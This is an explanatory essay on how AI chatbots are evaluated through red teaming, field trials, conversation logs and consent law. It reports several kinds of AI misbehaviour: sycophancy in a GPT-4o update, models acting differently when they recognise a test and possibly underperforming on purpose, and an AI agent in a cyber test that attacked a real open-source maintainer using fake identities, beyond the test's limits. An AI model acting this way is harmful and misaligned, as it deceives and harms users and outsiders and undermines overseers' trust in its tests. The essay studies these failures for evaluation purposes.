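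The method can't measure failures that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore still considers red teaming and other targeted tests necessary for rare but severe harms. Outside evaluators also can't see a company's private conversations. Using WildChat, a public collection of older chats, instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still useful for outside evaluation.

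Other researchers make a rare failure more common on purpose, then use the resulting failures to estimate its normal rate. Reichherzer and colleagues compare versions of a model from before and after training meant to suppress the failure, to work out how the training changed the probability of each next word. They then push the model in the opposite direction until it fails often enough to count. In 37 of 41 cases, their estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled replies, they could estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. Measuring rates that low directly can take hundreds of thousands of replies.

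This method requires access to the model's word probabilities and a failure that someone has already identified. The result applies only to the prompts the researchers chose, so a developer would still need to know how often users write something similar. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one version of the model and repeatedly shifts sampling towards half-finished replies that seem more likely to end in a failure.

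Even failures far rarer than these can matter. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times if a billion people kept AI agents running continuously.

### Behaviour under observation

All these calculations assume that people and models behave the same way in a test as they do afterwards. But people often behave differently in a test, which social scientists call the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where researchers studied workers' output in the 1920s and 1930s. Later researchers have disputed how much the original studies show.

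Suppose the meal planner suggests an unsafe dish in 1 of 1,000 menus, and parents catch 90% of these mistakes when they know that evaluators will read the log, but only 60% otherwise. The test would show one unsafe dish served per 10,000 menus, but in ordinary use there would be four. Recruiting more parents would make the evaluators more confident in their estimate without correcting this error.

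Comparisons between groups are more reliable if being observed changes both groups equally. But observation may make parents using a chatbot more careful while changing less for parents using a cookbook, who were already reading every ingredient. To reduce this effect, evaluators can run longer tests, so that people have time to return to their habits, and use logs instead of an observer.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than Anthropic's other recent models. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. Its researchers also examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, and in 43% of the transcripts they linked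 awareness of being tested to a choice the model made (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, citing the model's system card).

A model that is aware of being tested does not necessarily behave better. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report raises the possibility that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much awareness of testing changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic found only modest effects for the earlier Sonnet 5.

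The possible error grows quickly as models get better at recognising tests. If a model recognises half of all tests and never misbehaves in those, evaluators will measure half its real failure rate. If it recognises 95% of tests, they will measure a twentieth of that rate.

Field testing has an advantage here because people using a chatbot for ordinary purposes send it ordinary messages, while a red team's messages are probably easier to recognise as a test. OpenAI's replayed conversations largely avoid both kinds of observation effect. The users didn't write their messages to test the new model, and GPT-5.2 classified the replays as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. However, no user reads the new replies, so a replay can show that the planner would have suggested the cashew pesto, but not whether the parent would have served it.

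## What use after release has shown that earlier tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI tested a new version of its model GPT-4o on a small number of ChatGPT users, who seemed to like it. The company then released it to everyone, but began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what each of the company's tests had indicated before the release.

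### The update that users liked

OpenAI had combined several changes to the model, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The model generally did well on automated tests of its behaviour and of skills such as maths and coding. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. OpenAI used red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new features, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. A red team looking for forbidden content might have missed the problem anyway, because a flattering reply needn't contain any.

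Experienced staff also spent time chatting with the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

The test with live users was an A/B test, in which a company gives some people a new version and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. It resembled a field test, since real people were using ChatGPT for their own purposes. But OpenAI measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, all of which can improve when a chatbot flatters people.

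Suppose 90% of rated conversations are about ordinary tasks, and both the old and the new model get a thumbs-up in 80% of them. The other 10% are about personal problems, where users give a thumbs-up to 60% of the old model's frank replies and 90% of the new model's flattering ones. The overall approval rate rises from 78% to 81%, so the new model looks better to the company, even though the whole increase comes from flattery.

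OpenAI had also used thumbs-up ratings to train the update, so a good result on that measure was weak evidence that the model had become more helpful. The result may partly have reflected the model's training to earn such ratings.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere later found a similar pattern with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they had apparently already adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, and many of these users expressed regret. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal harm that users recognise, but users who are pleased with a false belief have no reason to give one.

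OpenAI reviewed a model's general behaviour less formally than its safety risks. It had to choose between favourable numbers and a vague unease among some of its experts, and it decided to trust the users' reactions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

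The company then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It committed to blocking a release over problems with behaviour, even if the A/B test looked good and the only evidence of a problem was expert judgement. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

These changes deal mainly with problems that someone can notice before release. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Companies have turned to their records of real conversations to study that.

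### Counting distress in conversation logs

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of conversations, so companies have language models classify them. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress, had outside mental health experts review the guides, and published its first estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model removed conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for several kinds of risk.

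| Source | What the classifier looked for | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of users in a week |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of users in a week |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% of users in a week |
| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% of conversations |
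| Sharma and colleagues, December 2025 | Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% of conversations |

The two companies' figures aren't comparable because one counts people and the other counts conversations. OpenAI's figures are much smaller when it counts messages instead. For example, possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages.

OpenAI's percentages are small, but Platformer calculated that with 800 million weekly users, they meant about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. Some people may belong to more than one group. The weekly figures also don't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share of users who show signs of emotional attachment could range from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to nearly 8%, if they are different people each week.

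OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve. It also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

A study of a much smaller set of logs shows how often such flags can be wrong. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and two researchers read every message it flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent ones. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such messages, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags there.

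Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a classifier could rate every moderate case as severe and still pass. They describe their results as a broad overview, not a precise measurement.

The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up around 40% of all conversations, so the overall average understates the risk in subjects such as relationships and lifestyle.

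Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026. About 6% of the users in the sample were asking what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was also twice as likely to be sycophantic when users pushed back against its answers (18% compared with 9%).

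Users sought life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, according to an internal OpenAI document described in Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). An employee had given the document to The New York Times. Nearly half of these conversations were about conflicts with other people. OpenAI's researchers had found that ChatGPT could inflame users' emotions, answered without gathering enough context, and gave firm answers to questions nobody can answer, such as whether a partner would love the user again. The gap between this figure of 15% and Anthropic's 6% may reflect different users or different definitions of advice, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI has not published the document.

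Companies can use what they find in logs to design new tests. Anthropic took conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had new models continue them as if the earlier replies were their own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship advice. OpenAI introduced a test called MentalHealthBench in September 2026. Over 80 psychologists and psychiatrists helped build it, and it checks, among other things, whether a chatbot asks for enough information, according to Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida*.

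### Harm that builds up over weeks

The chat logs of the 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues averaged about 250 conversations and 20,600 messages per person. Some had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. By comparison, the average dialogue in Google DeepMind's red teaming study, *STAR*, had about 16 turns.

In these logs, people and chatbots often built a false belief together. A user would suggest an idea, and the chatbot would rephrase it, praise it and call it hugely important. Around half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a conscious version of one of the characters. Another participant died by suicide.

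A red teamer with only an hour would have difficulty reproducing this harm. They could get the chatbot to praise a bad theory, but a single compliment may not violate any guardrail. The harm comes from what the user does after hundreds of compliments, such as neglecting work or avoiding friends who disagree. A tester who only pretends to believe the theory doesn't become more convinced of it when the chatbot praises it.

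The risk can grow as users change their behavior, even when the system's replies stay the same. Suppose a parent reads every ingredient label in the first week of using an AI meal planner, then checks 5% fewer each week than the week before. They check about 86% of labels in the fourth week and about 28% after six months. A red team would find nothing new, because the planner's menus are no worse. A four-week trial would detect only the start of the decline.

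Short trials also include too few of the people most at risk. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened attachment in a given week. At that rate, a trial the size of OpenAI and MIT's, which 981 people completed, would include one or two such people in any week. An earlier OpenAI analysis of more than 40 million interactions found that emotional conversations made up a large part of use for only a small group of the heavy voice users it studied, according to Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT*. If the harm falls mainly on a small group, the average change across a trial can be close to zero.

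OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance before the GPT-4o update, but their work was not yet part of the release process. In October 2025, the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

As in the almond biscuit example, danger can also build up across separate conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to deal with this, in which a model writes short notes about earlier signs of serious danger and ChatGPT can use the notes for a limited time. On difficult test cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers can't tell how many replies were still unsafe. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% or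 from 60% to 90%.

Outside researchers have also built tests from long conversations. *DelusionEval* (2026) divides transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 677 conversation histories. Researchers give each history to a newer chatbot and check how it replies. Current chatbots still showed behaviour typical of these spirals. The test measures how a chatbot responds once a conversation has gone wrong, but not whether the same chatbot would have let the conversation reach that point, because the user's earlier messages were responses to a different model.

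### Lawsuits, complaints and case notes

The earliest evidence of serious harm often comes from people who were hurt, or from their families. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers demanding better safeguards. Moore and colleagues describe both events. They also cite Olsen and colleagues, who reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful.

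Such reports can reveal a kind of harm that no evaluator had thought to test for. They also connect a conversation to events outside it, which a classifier can't do from the chat alone. For example, journalists had investigated some of the cases in Moore's study and confirmed that events described in the chats had happened.

But reports are weak evidence of how common a harm is. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's explanation, makes this point about press stories of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. A newspaper is more likely to cover a dramatic breakdown than a marriage that slowly gets worse, and a family can complain about a chatbot only if it knows the person was using one. Sharma and colleagues found people acting on false beliefs, but most of them still held those beliefs and so were unlikely to report anything.

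Publicity can also increase the number of reports while the harm stays the same. Moore and colleagues found many of their participants through a support group, and some participants had already appeared in the news. The researchers also excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They can therefore use the remaining logs to describe delusional spirals, but not to estimate what share of users experience them.

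A lawsuit begins with one side's account. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) argues that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances, which is true of lawsuits in general, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so. But a court can order a company to hand over internal records, which outside researchers cannot do. The mental health cases against OpenAI now form a single coordinated proceeding in California, and evidence from it may eventually show what the company knew.

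### What the logs leave out

Conversation logs avoid some of the main weaknesses of red teaming and trials. Users have real problems, nobody pays them to take part, and there are enough of them to reveal harms that affect one person in a thousand. But a log contains no comparison group, so researchers can't tell from it whether the chatbot caused the distress they find.

Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest. The romance may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed in the conversation may also have been more likely to express romantic interest. Changes over time are hard to interpret for similar reasons. Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that Claude users had rated. They couldn't tell whether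 Claude had changed, people had become more open about their problems, or a different group of users had started leaving ratings.

A company could get a comparison group by combining log analysis with an A/B test. In April 2025, OpenAI compared two groups of users but didn't measure sycophancy. In October, it measured signs of distress but had no comparable group of people without ChatGPT. OpenAI could give two versions to randomly chosen groups for several months and run its distress classifiers on both. Detecting a fall in the share of users flagged from 0.15% to 0.075% would take about 31,000 people per group, far more than most university trials can recruit but a small fraction of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. This would show which version was safer, but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

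Researchers also learn little from logs about what people do after closing the chat. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. Other users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and came back to say they regretted it. The true number of such cases is probably higher, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice won't return to say so. Anthropic likewise says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. It suggests interviewing people after they get advice.

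The companies also control most of the evidence, because they choose what to count, how to define it and when to publish. OpenAI used the same guides to teach its model how to respond and to track how well it did. On difficult mental health conversations, its automated test rated the updated GPT-5 as 92% compliant, up from 27% for the previous version. Clinicians comparing the updated model with the older GPT-4o found only 39% fewer undesirable replies. The two results don't contradict each other, because the baselines differ. The clinicians provide a more independent check, although they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

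Companies have a good reason to restrict access to the conversations themselves. People tell chatbots about abuse, illness and suicidal thoughts, and unusual details may identify them even after their names are removed. Moore and colleagues also decided not to release their participants' full logs. Anthropic's researchers worked with automated summaries of groups of conversations, and privacy rules kept them from linking one person's chats over time. This protects users but makes gradual harm harder to study.

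Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding totals, definitions and error rates. The finding that 15% of ChatGPT conversations seek life advice doesn't identify anyone, yet the public learned of it only through a leak. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They also want companies to publish safety study results, favourable or not.

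Researchers can obtain some logs without a company's help. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, built a tool that let 52 people donate their chat histories while protecting their privacy. The 140,000 donated prompts let the researchers follow each person over time. They looked for people treating a chatbot as an authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to leave a job. This had become more common, both among the donors and in 68,000 prompts from public collections. The donors often didn't realize they used chatbots this way, and expressed dissatisfaction when the tool showed them. Fifty-two volunteers can't represent all users, but researchers can ask them what they did with the advice.

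## Consent, safety and law when tests involve people

The volunteers who donated their chat histories chose to take part in a study, but a realistic test can also affect people who didn't. Suppose parents sign consent forms to try out a meal planner at home for a month, and one child's classmate, who has a sesame allergy, comes to dinner. The classmate's family hasn't consented to the test, and nobody has entered the allergy into the planner. A laboratory test wouldn't have put the classmate at risk, but it also wouldn't have shown how families use the planner when they have guests.

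Telling people about a test may change their behaviour, but not telling them takes away their choice. Evaluators can't fully avoid this dilemma. Researchers running a study on Reddit deliberately didn't tell people about it, while evaluators in a British cyber test never expected outsiders to be involved.

### Secret AI debaters on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich had AI accounts join these arguments without telling anyone. They wanted to know how well language models can change people's minds.

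*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the procedure. For each post, language models drafted 16 replies and another model picked the best in a tournament. The winning reply appeared after a random delay. Some replies were generic. Others were tailored to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from the person's earlier posts. Still others came from a model trained on comments that had changed people's minds. The researchers had told the models not to prioritize ethical considerations.

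One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released and found that 43% claimed some identity or personal experience.

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. They apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They said that they had checked every comment for harmful content and that the university's ethics committee had approved the study.

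On 26 April the moderators told the community about the experiment. They objected that the researchers had manipulated members instead of just observing them, and had not asked first. The moderators had helped with other studies, and they pointed out that OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without involving unwitting participants. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Losing that trust would also harm members who never met one of the AI accounts.

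The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. According to the reply they quoted, the ethics commission had given the lead researcher a formal warning, but the university considered the risks minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company was considering legal action. The university then said it would investigate and review how it assesses such studies. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) cites a university spokesperson as saying that the researchers had decided not to publish.

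The evidence came from a natural setting, where people didn't know about the test. The Decoder counts 1,783 comments and 137 "deltas", the mark a poster awards for a changed view, or about one for every 13 comments. But a comment might have persuaded someone through its argument or through a false claim of personal experience with the problem. Readers can't separate these explanations using the released archive, because it doesn't show which model or which version of the experiment produced each comment.

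Other researchers have studied AI persuasion with participants' consent. The studies in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) were online survey experiments approved by an Oxford ethics committee, an MIT committee and an assurance board at the UK AI Security Institute. People can also consent without being told everything. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), participants agreed to take part and could stop at any time, but learned only afterwards that their partner had been an AI. Unlike the members of r/ChangeMyView, they knew they were in an experiment. The Zurich team could have kept more of the forum's realism by asking the moderators for permission, though the moderators might have refused.

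### A cyber test that reached outsiders

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether new AI models could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it ran a security challenge in which AI agents attacked a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data. To see the most the agents could do, AISI switched off the developers' misuse filters and let them download tools from the internet.

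AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

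The attempt failed because a student at the University of Texas at Dallas recognised the code as malicious and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the student didn't realise the accounts arguing back were AI agents, and for a while doubted his own conclusion. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Still, much like the members of r/ChangeMyView, the student and the maintainer had become part of a test without knowing it. That test was supposed to involve only a simulated network.

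AISI gives several reasons why agents went out of bounds. The task was hard, and in some runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because AISI hadn't thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

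In October 2026, AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses. When AISI replayed the situation and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). Asked separately, it often agreed that the attack would be harmful. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic resumed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

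These replays let researchers study the behaviour without involving another maintainer, but they are less realistic than the original event because a model may recognise a simulation. AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is outside cyber tests.

A test can reach outsiders by accident as well as through deliberate internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three other incidents in which Claude models got onto the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. Meta had a similar accident in July, when one of its models altered a real website's database. Even when a test has no human participants, the evaluator therefore needs to ask who would be affected if the model got outside the test environment.

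### What the safeguards cost

Informed consent means that people learn what a study involves and agree to it beforehand. It protects their right to choose, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Suppose evaluators invite 100 parents to test the meal planner, and 40 accept. These 40 are careful and catch 90% of its mistakes, while the other 60 would have caught only 60%. Parents in the trial will miss 10% of the mistakes, but the full group of 100 would have missed 28%.

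Telling participants what a study involves can also affect the result. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) studied how people respond to manipulative behaviour by chatbots. The researchers warned participants that some scenarios might be misleading or emotionally manipulative, and let them skip any they disliked. This was fair to the participants, but people who expect manipulation are probably better at spotting it.

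Before a study begins, a review board, usually a committee at a university or hospital, checks that the risks are justified. Review takes time, and the board can require changes that make the study less natural, such as telling people they are talking to an AI. Approval does not guarantee that the risks are justified, as the Zurich study showed. A board that considers only the people a study plans to recruit may also overlook others it could affect, such as the maintainer of an unrelated software project.

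Debriefing lets researchers withhold some information during a study and correct it afterwards. In the experiments in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned that what they read might be inaccurate. Everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy received a corrective debriefing before leaving. This makes the conversation only slightly less realistic, but it prevents researchers from observing how a false belief develops over the following months. Debriefing is also much harder on a public forum, because people may read a comment without leaving any trace. After its incident, AISI worked with the software platform GitHub to notify users the agent had contacted, which was the nearest thing to a debriefing for people who had never agreed to take part.

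Stopping rules set out when evaluators must end a test. Ending the meal planner trial as soon as a parent served an unsafe dish would protect the children, but the trial might end before parents had grown careless, which is what the evaluators wanted to study. They could instead check every menu and replace the unsafe ones before parents saw them. The trial could then run for months, though parents would be learning to trust a safer planner than the real one.

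A stopping rule also works only if somebody notices that it applies. AISI shut down all runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed for the test as it ran.

Containment limits what a system can reach. AISI (2026) wrote in its October analysis that evaluation environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected." A completely sealed network would have protected the maintainer, but real attackers can download tools and look things up, so a test without internet access could underestimate what a model can do. As a compromise, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access (*Building a more secure environment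 for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Evaluators can also replace the dangerous task with a harmless one, as NIST did with television spoilers, but they then have to show that the results carry over to the dangerous task.

Evaluators can red team a system before any participant uses it. The *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) describes how NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, did this with an AI assistant for people who care for older adults. Five staff members from outside the project tried 28 prompts. They tested whether the assistant avoided making medical diagnoses, how it responded to a crisis, and whether it served people from different backgrounds equally well. They also repeated and rephrased questions to see whether the answers stayed the same.

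The assistant never gave a diagnosis or advice on medication, and the testers found no invented facts. But it repeated users' names back to them after they disclosed a crisis, its answers were poorly tailored to different cultures and circumstances, and its citations were confusing. The testers found these faults before any caregiver encountered them. NORC then added a filter for personal information, trained the assistant on more material to tailor its answers better, and tidied up the citations.

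The testers were NORC employees, some of them posing as ordinary users, and an exhausted caregiver might write something none of them thought of. The test was also small, with only 28 prompts. Even if those had been a random sample of caregivers' questions and none had failed, the assistant could still fail on about one question in ten. Such red teaming can remove obvious dangers before a field test, but the field test needs its own protections. NORC continues to review transcripts and plans more red teaming as the assistant takes on new uses.

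### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats field testing and red teaming separately. Article 60, as adopted in 2024, allows developers to test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. These systems are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Software that ranks job applicants would be one such system, but a family's meal planner probably would not.

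The developer has to submit a plan to a national authority and get its approval, though in some countries 30 days without an answer counts as approval. The test may last six months and be extended once for another six. Qualified people have to oversee it, and the developer has to report serious incidents. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard whatever the system predicts, recommends or decides. For example, an employer can reconsider an applicant whom the software ranked too low, as long as nobody else has been hired yet.

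Article 61 requires informed consent. Before the test, the developer must clearly tell participants its purpose, its length, any inconvenience and their rights, including how to ask for a decision to be reversed. The developer must also document their consent and give them a copy. Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. The law makes an exception for police systems when asking for consent would prevent the test, but the test must then not harm the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

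These rules would prohibit secretly testing hiring software on real applicants. They protect outsiders less clearly, because the Act defines the subject of a test as a person who participates in it. The classmate at the dinner table might not count as a subject, even if the Act covered meal planners.

Article 55 covers red teaming. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Their developers must evaluate them with up-to-date methods, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce such risks. The article doesn't require field tests, so a developer could comply without observing ordinary users.

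Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, Article 55 applied from 2 August 2025 and Articles 60 and 61 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems and extending Article 60 to more kinds of products. Anyone planning a test therefore needs to check the version in force at the time.

### Research rules and product changes

In the United States, the main protection for people in research is the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations. It covers research that federal agencies conduct or pay for, and many universities apply it more widely. Researchers generally need a review board's approval and the participants' informed consent. A board can waive consent if, among other things, the risk is minimal and the study would not be practical without the waiver. Separate federal rules cover trials of drugs and medical devices.

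The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that compares two versions of its own product to decide which to release usually falls outside the rule, because no federal agency is funding the work and the company isn't trying to produce such knowledge. Consumer protection and privacy laws still apply, but they don't normally require approval from a review board. A university team would need that approval to test whether a flattering chatbot makes people more impulsive, while OpenAI could give some ChatGPT users a more flattering model in April 2025 as part of an ordinary update.

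Critics of strict research rules argue that this difference encourages the wrong behaviour. If a careful experiment means months of paperwork and possible public anger, a company may change the product for everyone without measuring the effects. Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the share of users who become dependent on it from 0.15% to 0.25%. A trial with 50,000 people on each version would probably reveal the increase, though about 50 additional people would become dependent. If the company released the new version to 100 million people without a trial, about 100,000 more would become dependent, and people might never trace the increase to the update.

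The numbers are a good argument for running trials, but a much weaker one for running them without review. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on some users first, but an outside reviewer might have asked how the company would notice if users liked something that was bad for them. Research faces stricter rules than product changes, which could also be a reason to review risky product changes instead of relaxing the rules for research.

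The argument doesn't help the Zurich researchers much either. ChatGPT's users know they are talking to a chatbot whose maker changes it from time to time, but members of r/ChangeMyView had come to argue with other people. The study presented them with an invented rape victim, which no product update would have done.

Review can be lighter when the risk is lower. MIT's committee exempted the conspiracy experiments from its full requirements, and the researchers still asked for consent and corrected the false claims afterwards. The critics are right that review can be slow, and a company that tests hundreds of small changes a year couldn't send each one to a full committee. Such a company could approve a new button colour with little review and look most closely at changes that might affect how people cope with distress or how much they depend on a chatbot, though the Common Rule doesn't require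 it to.
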